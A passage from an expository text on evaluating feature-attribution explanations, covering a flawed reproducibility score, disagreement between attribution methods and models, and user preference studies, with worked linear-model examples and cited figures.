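This score can penalise a correct explanation. Suppose the model is $f = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, with both features at 1 and a baseline of zero. The attributions $0.5x_1$ and $0.5x_2$ are exactly what the features contribute. When a feature changes, its attribution and the output change by the same amount, so $R = 1$. Removing either feature lowers the output by 0.5, so $F = 0.5$ and the score is 0.79. An explanation that always gives each feature 0.5, regardless of the input, has the same $F$. If the undefined correlation counts as zero, this explanation scores 0.35, which is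 better because lower scores are better.

For artificial data, Tan and colleagues also define a more direct measure, the cosine similarity between the attributions and the known importance of the features. It doesn't have the same fault, so low scores on it would be better evidence of a failure across data types.

Their remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, slightly alters each feature several times without changing the prediction, recomputes the explanation and records how much the feature's attribution changes. They treat large changes as a sign of unreliability, but in the linear example the attributions should change when the features do. They report that the procedure reduced inversion by 1.8 per cent on average on artificial data, which is a small gain on a questionable score.

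### When methods disagree about one model

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about what they consider disagreement between explanations. They then measured disagreement in several ways, including the share of top features that two methods share and whether those features have the same sign. Popular methods often disagreed about the same prediction, and practitioners tended to choose between them using ad hoc rules.

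Methods can disagree without any of them having failed, because they measure different quantities. For the phrase "not good", occlusion, Shapley values and LIME all ranked "not" first, but occlusion gave "good" a negative score and the other two gave it a positive one. A user therefore has to decide which quantity is relevant.

When two calculations should give the same number, disagreement between them shows an error. For example, if two runs of KernelSHAP with different random samples differ widely, at least one is inaccurate. The same is true of integrated gradients with 50 and 500 points, or of two implementations of Grad-CAM applied to the same layer. A linear model is a useful check because, with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley values and DeepLIFT should all give $w_i x_i$.

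### When one method disagrees across models

An explanation method may give different results for an LSTM and a convolutional network because the networks use different words. Suppose both classify "a terrible, awful film" as negative, but masking "awful" lowers the predicted probability of that class from 0.9 to 0.4 in one and leaves it at 0.9 in the other. Their occlusion maps should then differ. Networks with similar accuracy can still differ in this way, since either word is enough to get the right answer.

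One can test for such a difference without an explanation method by making the same change to the input of both networks. The result may still depend on how each network handles mask tokens, which one can check by repeating the test with an ordinary neutral word in place of the mask. If the difference persists, it probably comes from the networks themselves.

If two networks gave the same output for every possible input, any difference between their explanations would come from the method. LRP can produce such a difference, but gradients can't. Trained networks almost never match this closely, so in practice the comparison has to include a second method applied to the same network.

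On EfficientViT-B2, for example, Grad-CAM puts 27 per cent of its attribution on the object and VarGrad puts 57 per cent. Both methods explain the same network, so its use of the background can't account for the gap. But the gap doesn't prove that VarGrad is more faithful, because Grad-CAM's map could be the better one if the network relied heavily on the background.

### What people prefer for each type of data

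In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to compare explanations of classifiers for images, text, audio and sensor data. Participants generally preferred explanation by example, which shows similar training examples instead of scoring parts of the input. The exception was sentiment classification of text, where they preferred LIME's highlighted words.

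The format may explain much of this. Most people can readily understand a highlighted word, but they would need training to interpret a highlighted stretch of a sensor recording. The preference for LIME on text therefore does not necessarily mean that LIME is more faithful on text than on images.

Such preferences are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, because the participants can't see what the network computed. Atanasova and colleagues raise a similar objection to human evaluations and add that annotators often disagree with one another.

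Their own results show that an explanation can agree with human annotations without being faithful to the model. For the LSTM on film reviews, the gradient norm scored 0.108 for agreement with the words that people had marked, compared with 0.079 for a random ranking. It scored 0.106 on untrained LSTMs with random weights, so training accounted for almost none of the agreement above chance.
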